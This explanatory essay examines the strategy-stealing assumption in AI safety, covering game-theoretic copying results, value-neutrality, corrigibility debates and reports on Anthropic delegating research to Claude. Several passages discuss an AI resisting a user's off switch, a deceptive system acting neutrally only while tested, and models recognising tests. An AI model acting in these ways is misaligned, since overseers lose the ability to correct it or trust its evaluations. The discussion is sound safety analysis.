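Taylor proved a statement about a game. People sometimes cite the strategy-stealing assumption as if she had proved that too, but the step from the game to the world needs premises of its own:

- Symmetry. Equal amounts of resources give humans and AIs the same options, with the same effects.
- A fixed prize. Nothing that anyone does changes the total amount of influence to be divided.
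- Knowledge of the rival's policy. Humans know, or can work out, what they are supposed to copy.
- Divisibility. Humans can form groups as large as the rival, each able to act as the rival does.
- Influence as the only aim. Humans care about their share of the prize and nothing else that happens along the way.

Finnveden's sorting of the ways strategy-stealing could fail is useful here because each of his categories corresponds to one of these premises.

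His largest category covers cases where the symmetry breaks. Step 4 of the proof fails in these cases because a team that copied the AI would get less than the AI does. Besides the advantages of simple and easily checked goals, the category includes human fragility, to the extent that some values need living humans to decide how to spend resources and others don't. It also includes the advantage of having values that are easy to argue for, which lasts as long as humans remain an important part of the strategic environment.

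How much humans lose this way depends on how large their share is to begin with. Suppose an AI is twice as effective as every human group of its size. If it starts with 1% of the resources, it gets 2 parts out of 101 and humans fall from 99% to about 98%. If it starts with 10%, it gets 2 parts out of 11 and humans fall from 90% to about 82%. Humans who start with a large majority can therefore keep one despite a single advantage of this kind.

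Taylor's definition of symmetry is also stricter than ordinary fairness. In another game, five people each name a partner, and anyone who isn't in a mutual pair pays a dollar to each of the others. Nobody has a built-in advantage, but the game isn't symmetric in her sense, because if players 1 and 2 swap places, player 3 still names the same person as before. Many real strategies are also aimed at someone in particular, such as an alliance with one country or an attack on one company. Even when a strategy has no target, the best way to gather resources depends on where a party is and what it already has. To copy a rival, a party therefore has to translate the rival's policy into its own circumstances, and Taylor left open how to do this.

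The fixed-prize premise can fail because of threats, which let a reckless party gain in ways that a cautious one can't copy. Finnveden adds that some groups want others to have less, and may try to reduce the total to achieve this. He also points to public goods, such as precautions against extinction. Suppose that the world's resources are worth 100 units, and that a precaution that uses up 10 units would prevent the loss of 50. Humans with 99% would save 49.5 units, so they should supply the 10. An AI with 1% would save only half a unit, so it leaves this to the humans. The humans end up with 89 of the remaining 90 units, or 98.9%, so the AI's free-riding hardly changes the shares. But if the humans had split into 99 groups that each copied the AI, no group would have supplied the 10 units, so in this case humans have to act together instead of copying the AI.

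Races like the one Carlsmith describes can shrink the prize too. Suppose that two equal parties each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each can burn some of its holdings to get there faster, and they divide the new galaxy in proportion to what they burned. If each does the best it can given the other's choice, both burn half of their holdings. Each then finishes with a quarter of the old galaxy and half of the new one, or 0.75 of a galaxy. They could have had a whole galaxy each by agreeing not to race. Symmetry still gives them equal shares, but because the prize isn't fixed, equal shares don't determine how much each party ends up with.

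Finnveden's remaining category covers humans' other aims. Besides staying alive, people want to keep in touch with the rest of the world without going mad, and to satisfy many other preferences in the meantime. To defend themselves as well as an AI does, they might have to live in sealed bunkers and avoid outside ideas. The proof would still apply to a group that did this, but most people would think it a terrible way to keep their share.

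Two of the eleven failures Christiano lists don't appear in the sorting. One is the drift of human values over generations, which conflicts with the model's assumption that the people who collect the prize want the same things as the people who played for it. The other is influence through simulations, which may not be divisible the way a prize is.

The sorting also has no category for the remaining two premises. Divisibility is the less worrying of the two, since large majorities lose little to leftover players. In practice, though, some human resources are hard to split. An army under one command can't easily become nine independent groups that each act like an AI company.

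The need to know the rival's policy is a more serious problem, though in theory humans can sometimes do without this knowledge. If the number of possible actions is finite and humans know how likely each value of x is, John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that a single randomised policy would secure them the same share whatever the rival does. But working out this policy requires the complete rules of the game, which nobody knows for the real world. Humans might also need to randomise together in secret as one large coalition, which copying was supposed to make unnecessary. So, like the gomoku player, they would have a good strategy available but be unable to find it.

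### Is the assumption a fair default?

Christiano proposes presuming that humans can match an AI of the same size until someone identifies a specific advantage that humans can't match. This default is as much a way of analyzing the question as a belief about the world.

Wei Dai thought this put the burden of proof in the wrong place. An AI that respects its users' wishes will also respect their mistaken ones, and an unaligned AI can exploit those mistakes. He saw no justification for assuming success until someone explained in detail how an AI could defer to people and still plan as well as a rival that defers to nobody.

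*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* goes further, arguing that the conditions do not hold "even approximately" in many of the scenarios that people commonly imagine. An AI that is much more intelligent than people has options that they lack, and some values are easier to pursue than others. The model also assumes that there are several competing powers, that at least some AI systems are aligned, and that humans can use them. The post argues that Taylor's theorems offer little support, since Theorem 1 concerns a very special kind of game and Theorem 2 requires both a large coalition and knowledge of the other players' strategies. It concludes that making the strategy-stealing assumption true would require solving most of what people call the alignment problem, so assuming it doesn't divide that problem into easier parts.

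According to the post, the framework is still somewhat useful where success depends mostly on a single resource. In the computer game StarCraft, for instance, the conventional wisdom is that the player with the higher income will win in the long run. The two sides have different units and can't copy each other's moves, but both can see that they need more income. If computing power or energy played the same role in the real world, humans could compete with an AI without deciphering its plans, as long as they gathered that resource as fast as it did.

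The commenter who thought that the argument would hold for any ratio accepted that humans would keep their share if all the assumptions were true. This commenter admired the details of Christiano's essay but would have concluded instead that the assumption is "more-or-less totally false" and not worth anyone's time. A reviewer recommended the essay because its list of ways the assumption could fail was persuasive evidence that the assumption was mostly false, and that an unaligned AI would have influence out of proportion to its size even in conditions close to ideal.

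Some of this criticism makes a point Christiano already accepts, that the assumption fails without alignment. Most of his essay is about what could still go wrong once people have solved alignment. His defenders argue that the fixed-prize premise would then be nearly right for anyone who cares mainly about long-run resources, with rare exceptions such as an accident that destroyed everything within reach. Critics answer that wars and races for territory are not rare exceptions. Even if no war broke out, the possibility of one would change what the parties could demand from each other.

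Which side is right depends partly on what people use the default for. It can help them find problems even if it is false, because each failure identifies an advantage that humans would have to remove or offset. It is a much weaker reason to think that a particular AI is safe. Someone who argued that an AI could do little harm because humans hold 90% of the world's resources would need all five premises to hold, at least roughly, for that AI. The critics have given good reasons to doubt symmetry in particular, and Taylor's theorem can't resolve those doubts because it assumes symmetry.

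## What copying a strategy requires

In Taylor's proof, each human team copies its rival without using any resources, and the copy works as well as the original. Real people would have to learn what the rival is doing, work out what the same strategy means in their own position, have the means to carry it out, and act before the opportunity is gone. They would also have to keep the part of the strategy that gains influence and drop the part that serves only the rival's goal. If any of these steps fails for an important strategy, humans lose influence relative to their rivals.

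### Learning a strategy and carrying it out

People may be unable to copy an AI's strategy because they can't conceive of it, or because they understand it but can't carry it out. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates both failures with hedge funds. A fund may keep its methods so secret that a competitor has nothing to copy. Or the competitor may learn that the fund trains a machine learning model on old market data, but have no employees who can build one.

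How much the competitor needs to know depends on its skill. A competitor with no engineers couldn't use a general description of the model, but with the training source code and exactly the same data, it could produce the same model without understanding how the model works. A very skilled competitor might need only the instruction to make as much money as possible, because its staff would find an equally good method.

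The essay concludes that any sufficiently detailed description makes a strategy easy to execute, but another of its examples shows that this is too strong. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, searches through many possible continuations before it moves. Someone with a complete printout of the program could still be unable to play like it. If a search covered 100,000 positions, a person who checked one every second would need more than a day to choose a single move. A group that has the code and data can do without the engineers, but it still needs computers. This is one reason the strategy-stealing assumption compares the AI with a human group that has similar resources.

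People may also refuse to use a strategy that they could carry out. Laws, customs and taboos rule out many ways of getting ahead. Wei Dai suggested that the best way for an unaligned AI to gather resources might involve running many computations that suffer, and that an AI might choose such a method to keep humans from copying it. A group that refused would have to find a substitute or accept a smaller share of resources.

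The essay treats coming up with the AI's strategies as the main difficulty, so it suggests that interpretability research, which tries to work out what is going on inside AI systems, could help. If researchers understood the strategies their systems were using, people could use those strategies for their own ends. But researchers need access to a system to study it, and an unaligned AI running on its own computers would have no reason to give them access. They could study only the systems people control, and hope that these had found the same strategies.

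### Restating the strategy for another position

The best way to gather resources depends on a player's position, so Taylor suggested interpreting an "action" as a rule that turns a player's circumstances into a strategy for gathering resources. A team that copies its rival would then apply the rival's rule to its own circumstances.

Suppose the rival lives beside a river and builds a dam. A human group in a desert can't copy the dam, but if the rival's rule is to build the cheapest source of power available, the group can follow it by building solar panels. However, the group sees only the dam, and the rival's rule might instead be to control whatever its neighbours can't do without. In that case, the group should buy wells. Seeing more of the rival's moves would help the group tell these rules apart, but it might have to act before it has seen enough.

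A group can copy the right rule perfectly and still fall behind if the dam returns 20% a year and the solar panels return 12%. One reply is that a riverbank is worth more than a patch of desert, so the two parties didn't start with equal resources. This preserves the assumption in this case but makes it harder to apply, because nobody can tell how much a group's resources are worth without knowing what they will eventually produce.

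A group can try to copy at three levels:

| What the group copies | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | A view of what the rival did | They may not suit the group's position, and the copy comes late |
| Plans | Knowledge of what the rival intends to do, and why | They may serve only the rival's goal |
| The procedure that finds plans | A planner as good as the rival's | Such a planner may be hard to build or to trust |

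Christiano means the last of these. The humans' AI would use the same facts about acquiring influence that the unaligned AI might discover, or equally useful ones.

Copying the procedure protects the group against some traps. Wei Dai described one in which an unaligned AI looks for a claim that would make it likely to win a future war if true, and that the humans' AI can't ask its users about. The unaligned AI adopts high confidence in the claim, waits for the humans' AI to do the same, and then proposes a settlement that greatly favours itself. The trap works only on a system that copies its rival's beliefs. Christiano wasn't sure he understood the example, but he repeated that he wasn't imagining literal copying.

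### Separating influence from the rival's goal

Wei Dai doubted that the humans' AI could use the rival's procedure, even in principle. An unaligned AI is trying to achieve a particular long-term goal, not to acquire influence, and its planner searches for whatever achieves that goal best. People who haven't decided what they want have no such goal to give their planner. A plan for making paperclips may not contain a separate part that they could reuse for any purpose.

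Christiano replied that this is what the assumption is supposed to mean: people can translate good plans for long-term impact into plans for acquiring flexible influence. Wei Dai then asked whether the aligned AI would plan for the rival's goal and translate the result, or just look for a way to acquire flexible influence. Christiano said it would do the second, by looking for a strategy that was good for its user. He thought that even if the AI understood nothing about the user, it should do no worse than an AI looking for a strategy that helps with many different long-term goals.

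This makes the assumption clearer but gives no reason to believe it. It is still unproved that every strong plan for a fixed goal has a flexible counterpart that is about as strong. The claim is plausible for plans that consist of gathering money or energy, which are useful for almost any goal. It is less plausible when a plan is strong because its owner has already committed to something. Suppose an AI knows exactly which calculations it will ever need and can buy specialised chips for 80 units of money each, while equally fast general-purpose chips cost 100 each. An undecided group has to buy the general-purpose ones. If each side spends 800 units, the AI gets ten chips and the humans get eight. The humans get fewer chips without having made a mistake, because they have to pay for flexibility that the AI doesn't need.

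The users might also fail to recognise what is worth having. Wei Dai's examples were control of strategic locations, technologies that take a long time to develop, and reputations. Christiano answered that if users expected the resources other agents were gathering to be more useful than their own, their AI would serve them better by gathering those resources too. In the comments on his essay, he added that the AI people deploy would learn from an even smarter one, whose valuations of resources would reflect all the information unaligned AIs have about which resources are helpful.

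Wei Dai thought this didn't go far enough, because people can know that they are falling behind without being able to do anything about it. Someone playing chess against a superhuman AI may see that the AI is getting the better position, but their only possible response is to hand every decision to an AI of their own that plays directly to win.

In chess, handing over the decisions works because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. An undecided group can't give its AI nearly as clear a goal. The closest Christiano came was an instruction to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". To follow it, a planner must judge which of two situations leaves its users with more influence, and there may be no single scale for that. His reply therefore depends on planners being as good at judging flexible influence as a rival is at judging progress towards its own goal. That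 may be true, but a rival with a simple goal has the easier task.

A plan can also use up things that the group will later want. Wei Dai raised this possibility but set it aside because Christiano's approach was meant only for an interim period of perhaps a thousand years, before anyone has used most of the universe's resources. That reasoning applies to distant stars but not to things found only on Earth, such as a living species. If a group copied an AI in destroying them, it would gain resources but have fewer options later.

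### Copying from one move behind

A group that can copy only what it has already seen is always one move behind. Suppose such a copier plays rock-paper-scissors, and the loser of each round pays the winner 1. The copier starts with rock and then plays whatever its rival played in the previous round. A rival who knows this can win every round.

| Round | Rival plays | Copier plays | Copier's total |
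|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper | Rock | −1 |
| 2 | Scissors | Paper | −2 |
| 3 | Rock | Scissors | −3 |
| 4 | Paper | Rock | −4 |

The copier never stops losing. Copying the rival's plan wouldn't help either, because the plan is to play paper, scissors and rock in turn, and the copier is already going through that cycle one step behind. To do better, it would have to copy the procedure of predicting the other player's next move and choosing the move that beats it. If both players were equally good at this, neither could expect to win more often than the other.

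Rock-paper-scissors is an unusual case. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) studies a simple copying rule for symmetric two-player games. The copier switches to its opponent's last action if that action earned strictly more than its own, and otherwise repeats its own last action. The idea came from an experiment in which people played against computer programs in a simulated market with two firms. On average, people easily beat every program except the one that imitated its opponent when the opponent was more successful.

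To find out how badly the copier could do, the economists gave it an opponent that knows exactly what the copier will do, never makes a mistake, plans for an endless future and cares only about its lead over the copier. They proved that in games with a finite number of actions, there is a limit to this lead unless the game contains a set of actions like rock, paper and scissors, in which every action loses to another in the set.

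In many games, a copier can fall only slightly behind its opponent. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, both get 0. Suppose the copier starts by swerving. Its opponent can drive straight and take a lead of 3, but the copier then drives straight in every later round, so the opponent can never get further ahead. Duersch and colleagues proved that in any symmetric game with two actions, the copier can never fall behind by more than the largest payoff difference possible in a single round. This is because only one of the two actions can beat the other, so once the copier has switched to it, the opponent can't win another round.

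The same low limit on how far a copier can fall behind applies to their models of arms races, public goods and shared natural resources. *Once Beaten, Never Again* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2012) established it for exact potential games, in which a single function gives how much any player would gain by changing its action. The limit applies only to the difference between the players' payoffs. In chicken, if both players keep driving straight, the copier falls no further behind, but both get nothing from then on.

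Two cooperating opponents can exploit a copier in a market where one opponent couldn't. In an example from *Unbeatable Imitation*, three firms choose how much to produce. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. At first the copier produces nothing and the two partners produce 22.5 units each, which earns each of them 1,012.5. In the next round the copier also produces 22.5, but one partner produces nothing and the other produces 68, which pushes the price down to 9.5. The copier loses 11.25 and the partner producing 68 loses 34, so the idle partner has done best. The copier then copies the idle partner and produces nothing, and the partners can start again. Every two rounds the partners earn 1,991 between them and the copier loses 11.25. A human group that copied whoever had just done best would be vulnerable to a pair of AIs that worked together in this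 way.

Luck can also mislead a copier. *Beatable Imitation in Symmetric Games with Perturbed Payoffs* (Tsakas, 2014) describes a game with three actions: low, medium and high. High beats low by 2 points, and every other pairing is a tie. A copier that loses once switches to high and stays there, because nothing beats it. Tsakas then adds small random changes to the payoffs, so that medium sometimes narrowly beats high and low sometimes narrowly beats medium. The opponent can use these chance wins to lead the copier from high to medium to low, then play high and win 2 points again. The cycle takes 5.5 rounds on average, so the opponent gains about 0.36 points per round, however small the random changes are.

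The copier in this game mistakes luck for a better strategy. Real groups often make the same mistake, and they can make it less often by waiting for more evidence before they switch. But waiting puts them further behind when the rival really has found a better strategy.

All of these results concern the same game repeated forever, in which no player grows or drops out. They show that being one move late need not be ruinous when losing a round doesn't affect later rounds. But when an early lead helps a player win later rounds, limiting the loss to one round's worth gives little protection, because that round may decide everything that follows.

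### Secrecy, scale and prizes for the first mover

Secrecy lengthens the copier's delay. A competitor that learns of a fund's trading method a year late has missed a year of profits, and the method may no longer work. Taylor worries that a small coalition can spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, which suggests that secrecy would hurt humans more than the AI.

Leaks from humans to the AI may matter less than they seem to, though. Suppose 99 human groups and one AI each make one useful discovery a year. If the human groups share theirs, and the AI spies on them all while hiding its own, each human group ends the year with 99 discoveries and the AI with 100. The human groups could stop the leaks by keeping their discoveries from one another, but then each group and the AI would have only one. Sharing leaves the human groups much better off and almost level with the AI, unless the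 AI's hidden discovery could decide the contest.

With increasing returns to scale, doubling a group's size more than doubles what it can produce. This helps a large majority if its members can combine, but otherwise can ruin it. Suppose a group's output is the square of its size. If humans hold 90 units of resources and an AI holds 10, the AI produces 100. Ninety human groups of one unit each would produce only 90 in total, so the human share of output would be 47%. Nine groups of ten units each would produce 900, which is 90% of all output. Humans therefore have to form groups big enough to build whatever the AI can build, but they don't all have to unite.

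Being late does the most harm when only the first party to arrive can take the prize. Patents and strategic locations can work this way, and so might distant galaxies. Suppose a fifth of all future resources will go to whoever first seizes some location, and the parties will divide the rest in proportion to what they already have. If an AI that starts with 1% of resources gets there first, it ends up with 20.8% of the total and humans get 79.2%. If there were five such prizes in succession, each worth a fifth of whatever was left, and the AI took them all, humans would end up with about 32%, even if they copied the AI perfectly after each seizure.

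But humans with 99% of the resources should usually reach these opportunities first, as in the factory example, if each of their groups is as quick as the AI. The groups would have to look for opportunities themselves, since a group that waits to see what the AI does will be too late. They would also have to act at the AI's speed. If people took a month to approve each move and the AI took an hour, the AI could reach nearly every opportunity of this kind first, despite its smaller share of the resources.

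## Delegating the work to AI systems

If people take a month to approve what an AI can do in an hour, they can keep up only by letting an AI of their own act for them. They would also need to delegate once AI systems are better than people at research, business and defence, because a group that relied on its own members' work would struggle to compete. Christiano therefore assumes that humans will have AI systems about as capable as any rival's, and that these systems will gather influence on their behalf.

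### When every capable AI wants something else

If every capable AI tries to make paperclips, only people who want paperclips gain by building one. In Taylor's model, 99 human teams and one AI could all choose to build a very capable AI, and each could get 1% of the prize, as the theorem requires. The whole future would still go to paperclips, because the human teams' systems would spend their shares on paperclips too. Christiano ranks alignment above the other ten failures on his list because humans could copy their rival perfectly in this way and still lose everything.

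Alignment might also fail only some of the time. Suppose humans with 99% of the world's resources delegate all of them to AI systems. If one system in ten is unaligned and every system manages the same amount, humans lose a tenth and end up with 89.1%. If every group uses copies of a single system, which has a 10% chance of being unaligned, humans keep 99% nine times out of ten and otherwise keep nothing. The average is 89.1% in both cases, but if the single system is unaligned, there may be nobody left who can repair the damage. Hubinger said in the comments on his *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019) that he expected most early advanced systems to be quite similar in their alignment, because developers would generally rather copy a system than design a new one. If he is right, the second case is more realistic.

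### Goals that are easy to measure

An AI can try to do whatever its user asks and still be much better at some tasks than others. Profit appears in a company's accounts every quarter, so engineers can train a system to increase it. Scoring whether a decision made the world better is much harder.

Hubinger wants AI systems to be value-neutral, meaning about equally good at serving any goal people might set. If people with many different goals each received a copy of a value-neutral system, each goal would keep about the share of influence it started with. In a 2019 post, he proposed measuring neutrality by calculating, for each goal, how much more of it someone could expect to achieve with the system than by doing nothing. The wider the spread of these gains, measured by their standard deviation, the less neutral the system. One commenter pointed out that impossible goals, such as building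 perpetual motion machines, would spoil this measure. No system can advance them, so even a perfectly fair one would seem to neglect them.

In 2020, Hubinger proposed a definition based on rankings instead of gains. It works as follows.

1. Choose a base distribution, which gives the probability of each possible action if nobody is aiming at anything in particular.
2. Rank the actions by how well they serve a goal U.
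3. Find the fraction q for which picking at random from the top q of the ranking serves U as well as the AI does. Researchers call a system that picks in this way a *quantilizer*.
4. The AI's *optimization power* for that goal, measured in bits, is −log₂ q. Each extra bit means that the matching fraction is half as large.
5. Repeat this for every goal in a set Y, each time using the system that the training procedure produces for that goal. The procedure is compatible with strategy-stealing if the standard deviation of the results is small.

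If train(U) is the system that the procedure produces for goal U, the standard deviation of opt_U(train(U)) over the goals in Y should be small. Hubinger defines the third step using the smallest fraction that does at least as well as the AI. But smaller fractions do better, so the definition makes sense only if "smallest" is changed to "largest".

Suppose a company can choose among 1,024 plans, all equally likely under the base distribution. Its AI can pursue profit, which is easy to measure, or make the company's home city a better place to live, which is hard to measure. On profit, the AI does as well as someone who always picks the best plan, so q is 1/1,024 and its optimization power is 10 bits. On improving the city, it does only as well as someone who picks at random from the best 128 plans, so q is 1/8 and its optimization power is 3 bits. The table compares procedure A, which produced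 this AI, with two others.

| Training procedure | Profit | Life in the city | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 3 bits | 3.5 |
| B | 6 bits | 5 bits | 0.5 |
| C | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

Procedure B is much closer to neutral than Procedure A and serves the city better, but a company at risk of failing would probably choose A. Procedure C is perfectly neutral but useless, because its systems do no better than chance. A group that wants to keep its influence therefore needs systems that are both powerful and neutral.

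Ranking plans lets us compare goals of very different difficulty, because reaching the top 1% of plans for curing a disease counts the same as reaching the top 1% of plans for filing a tax return. Ranking doesn't handle impossible goals, such as building a perpetual motion machine, because every plan is equally bad and so they all tie. Hubinger solves this by admitting only goals for which a narrower top slice of the ranking always does strictly better.

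The choice of base distribution causes more trouble. Hubinger suggested one that gives more weight to simpler policies. A commenter objected that someone in a very simple universe could write down a policy trillions of pages long in a prominent place, and the policy would then count as simple because a short program could specify its location. Another commenter noticed that an AI usually has to contain a description of its goal. Policies that serve a complicated goal are therefore longer and get less weight, so an AI that was equally good at everything would seem to have more power on complicated goals. Hubinger agreed that the definition should correct for this.

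### A chief executive with a lopsided assistant

Hubinger's example is Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. Pichai wants Google to make money, but presumably he also wants his family to be safe, other people to be happy and the world to be in a generally good state. Suppose he has an AI that tries to do whatever he tells it, but is much better at making money than at improving the world. He might give it a lot of power because it is so profitable, without realising that his other aims will lose out in the long run. Or he might realise this and do it anyway, because Google's competitors use similar systems.

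If Pichai later wants to use Google's influence to improve the world, he will find that his assistant is bad at it and that most of what he owns is suited to making money. This happens even though nobody in the story has built an unaligned AI and no rival has taken anything from him. Hubinger connected this to Christiano's scenario "going out with a whimper", in which goals that are easy to specify gradually win out over everything else people care about.

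A commenter asked why people couldn't just tell the AI not to push too hard on the aims it understands until it has worked out the others. This might help a person without competitors, but Google would lose ground to any company that didn't hold back. The commenter also doubted that anyone could separate a system's way of pursuing goals from the goals themselves, or that value-neutrality means much apart from a particular environment. Another commenter illustrated the second doubt with a maze that has two one-way doors. If half of the possible destinations lie behind each door, going through either one helps some goals and rules out others.

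Hubinger's property, value-neutrality, is easy to confuse with the strategy-stealing assumption, and he admitted that he had gone back and forth between the two. The assumption compares human groups with their rivals, while value-neutrality concerns how well a single kind of AI serves people with different goals. A system with 5 bits of power for every goal would be perfectly neutral but would lose to a rival with 10. If everyone used procedure A, there would be no unaligned rivals, but the people who cared most about their cities would still lose influence to those who cared most about profit. The two claims are nearly equivalent only if nearly all AI systems are copies of one design working for different people.

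Value-neutrality could also make delegation quicker. A supervisor who has to approve every strategy will block some that the group needs, because even good strategies can be hard to justify. Hubinger hoped that engineers could separate the part of a system that finds plans from the part that holds its goal. If they could show that the planning part was value-neutral, supervisors would only need to check the part that holds the goal, and could let the system use any clearly neutral strategy.

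One objection is that a deceptive system might behave neutrally only while someone was testing it. Hubinger replied that the test should examine the algorithm inside the system instead of its output. He accepted that a system could still cheat if it cared about what happened after the test, so engineers would need to rule that out too. Another commenter observed that staying switched on helps with almost every goal. An AI that prevented its users from switching it off could therefore score well on neutrality, so users need a separate reason to think they can stop it.

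### Whether an obedient AI can compete

Wei Dai thinks an AI that defers to people will lose to one that doesn't. For example, suppose a user believes that farmland will be the most valuable resource of the next century and tells her AI to buy it, but computer chips would give her far more influence. An unaligned AI competing with her would buy the chips. If her own AI defers to her, it will buy farmland and she will fall behind. If it overrules her whenever it knows better, she has to trust it completely. Dai called this a fundamental tension between long-term success and *corrigibility*, which here means leaving people able to correct the system.

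Christiano's answer is that the AI should serve the user's *short-term preferences-on-reflection*. These are the preferences about the near future that the user would have after careful thought, such as wanting to have more resources, understand the situation and stay in charge. The farmland buyer wants land because she thinks it will give her influence. On reflection she would prefer the chips, so an AI that served her in Christiano's sense would buy them and make sure she controlled them.

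A commenter worried that an AI focused on the short term would feed people junk food, because people enjoy it and avoid it only to stay healthy later. Christiano replied that people judge near-term events largely by their consequences, so someone who cares about being healthy in ten years prefers not to eat junk food today.

Christiano also distinguished between two similar-sounding instructions. An AI could estimate the user's values and then do whatever is best according to that estimate, which he thought would never be reliably corrigible, even with a very good estimate. Or it could do what the user wants, and one natural way to do that is to get into a good position to influence the world and ask the user later. The second instruction matches the idea of flexible influence because it leaves the choice of goal to the user. It also limits the damage from a wrong estimate. If an AI wrongly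 concludes that its user wants a garden, planting one today wastes her resources, but saving the money and asking her first loses very little.

Dai complained that Christiano's earlier writing described something much more modest. One kind of AI in it learned that its user wanted to make an appointment for Tuesday, or to fix a particular bug, and did not try to pursue very different short-term goals on the user's behalf. Dai suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing that his AI would be safe and broadly when arguing that it could compete. Christiano replied that the modest designs were components of a training process in which people repeatedly use a group of AI systems to train a faster one. He agreed that an AI with only the modest training would probably not be both aligned and competitive.

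People would still need a way to supervise plans they can't follow. Dai distinguished between *understanding* a plan, which means grasping the reasons for it yourself, and *evaluating* it, which means taking part in a procedure that gives it a score. For example, a person can learn that a mathematical proof is valid by running a program that checks it, without being able to explain the proof. An AI that could take only actions its user understood could never match a superhuman strategy, so Dai guessed that Christiano had evaluation in mind.

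But evaluation may work better for some goals than for others. People can reliably check a proof or a year's profits, but they have no reliable way to check whether a plan will leave humanity wiser in a century. If they approved plans by their scores, they would tend to favour the aims they could score most accurately. Christiano's solution to the supervision problem could therefore bring back the problem Hubinger described.

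### Whether the user can still switch it off

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who studied corrigibility before Christiano's essay, defined it more strictly. In their view, a corrigible AI must at least tolerate, and ideally assist, its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off. It must not manipulate or deceive the programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report that they are broken, and it must preserve the programmers' control over any new systems it builds.

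Dai noticed that Christiano's version could conflict with MIRI's. Suppose a user presses the off switch, but the AI concludes, rightly or wrongly, that she would want it to keep running if she thought about it properly. An AI that served the preferences she would have on reflection would then resist her, which MIRI's definition forbids.

Christiano answered that ideas like "shut down" and "remain in control" should mean what people would mean by them on reflection. If corrigibility is easy to learn, he expected that the AI would either let people correct it, do something they would prefer on reflection, or make a predictable mistake about what they want. He hoped that an AI smart enough to follow this debate could avoid that kind of mistake. But he also suggested that designers might want to enforce corrigibility in every case for robustness, even where people wouldn't choose it on reflection.

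A group might sensibly prefer an AI that always stops when told to, even if people sometimes interrupt useful work by mistake. Suppose the group has 100 units of influence and would lose 2 through such mistakes. An AI that ignores mistaken orders would save those 2 units, but the group would lose everything if that AI turned out to be unaligned. The second AI is the better choice only if the chance that it is unaligned is below 2%. This assumes that the off switch works and that people notice a problem in time to use it. If either is doubtful, obedience is less valuable.

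Dai raised two further difficulties. The AI might learn that its user wants it to be corrigible but misjudge how she would reflect, and so wrongly conclude that she would want it to keep running. It might also reflect on behalf of the wrong person, or start from a false picture of the user's mind. Christiano agreed that the AI still had to be trying to do the right thing, and said that getting this wrong seemed to be the main way people would fail.

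Both therefore accept that the plan needs an AI that is trying to serve its user, but they disagree about whether such an AI could plan as well as an unaligned one. They also leave open whose judgement should win when the user gives an order that the AI believes she would regret, even if nobody has talked her into giving it. For people who want to keep their influence flexible, the safest answer is Christiano's suggestion of an off switch that always works, because someone who can't stop an AI can't redirect it either.

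### What AI developers already hand over

AI companies have delegated a good deal of the research and programming for their next models to AI systems. Their experience is useful evidence because few organisations know more about supervising AI.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude to write software. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction when people brought more expertise to the session. This is the division of labour that Christiano hopes for, but the tasks were short and people could test the results.

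Claude has since taken on larger parts of Anthropic's own research. The company says Claude "leads" about a quarter of that research, as Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure, so producing the figure was itself partly delegated to AI.

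Supervision soon becomes the slowest step. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the constraint at Anthropic. If writing code takes 80% of a project's time and reviewing it takes 20%, an AI that writes ten times faster makes the project 3.6 times faster, and review then takes up 71% of the remaining time. Even if writing took no time, the project could go at most five times faster unless review sped up too. Each increase in writing speed therefore gives the company a stronger reason to hand the review to AI too.

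The best outside evidence of how much a developer gains by delegating research to AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that figure very uncertain. A developer that kept AI out of its research would therefore probably lose most of the acceleration, which supports the claim that humans can't compete without AI of their own.

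The finding doesn't show that AI helps equally with everything. METR warned that its index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement. We would expect this finding if Anthropic's training resembled procedure A, but we would see the same result if progress on harder-to-measure goals had been just as fast, because nobody has a comparable index for those.

People are also poor judges of how much they have delegated. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because individual gains don't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Outsiders have underestimated the speed-up. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times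 for the year.

For now, people remain in charge of the most important steps. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says AI mostly served as a research assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

### How far developers trust their own systems

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of its models and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey of employees, and METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions.

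Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case as a series of claims, each with a rating. It rates it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company. If they did, it rates it only "somewhat likely" that Anthropic's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The company therefore relies more on its models being trustworthy than on being able to stop them if they are not. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Claude, one of the systems assessed, reviewed the risk assessment, and the report includes that review.

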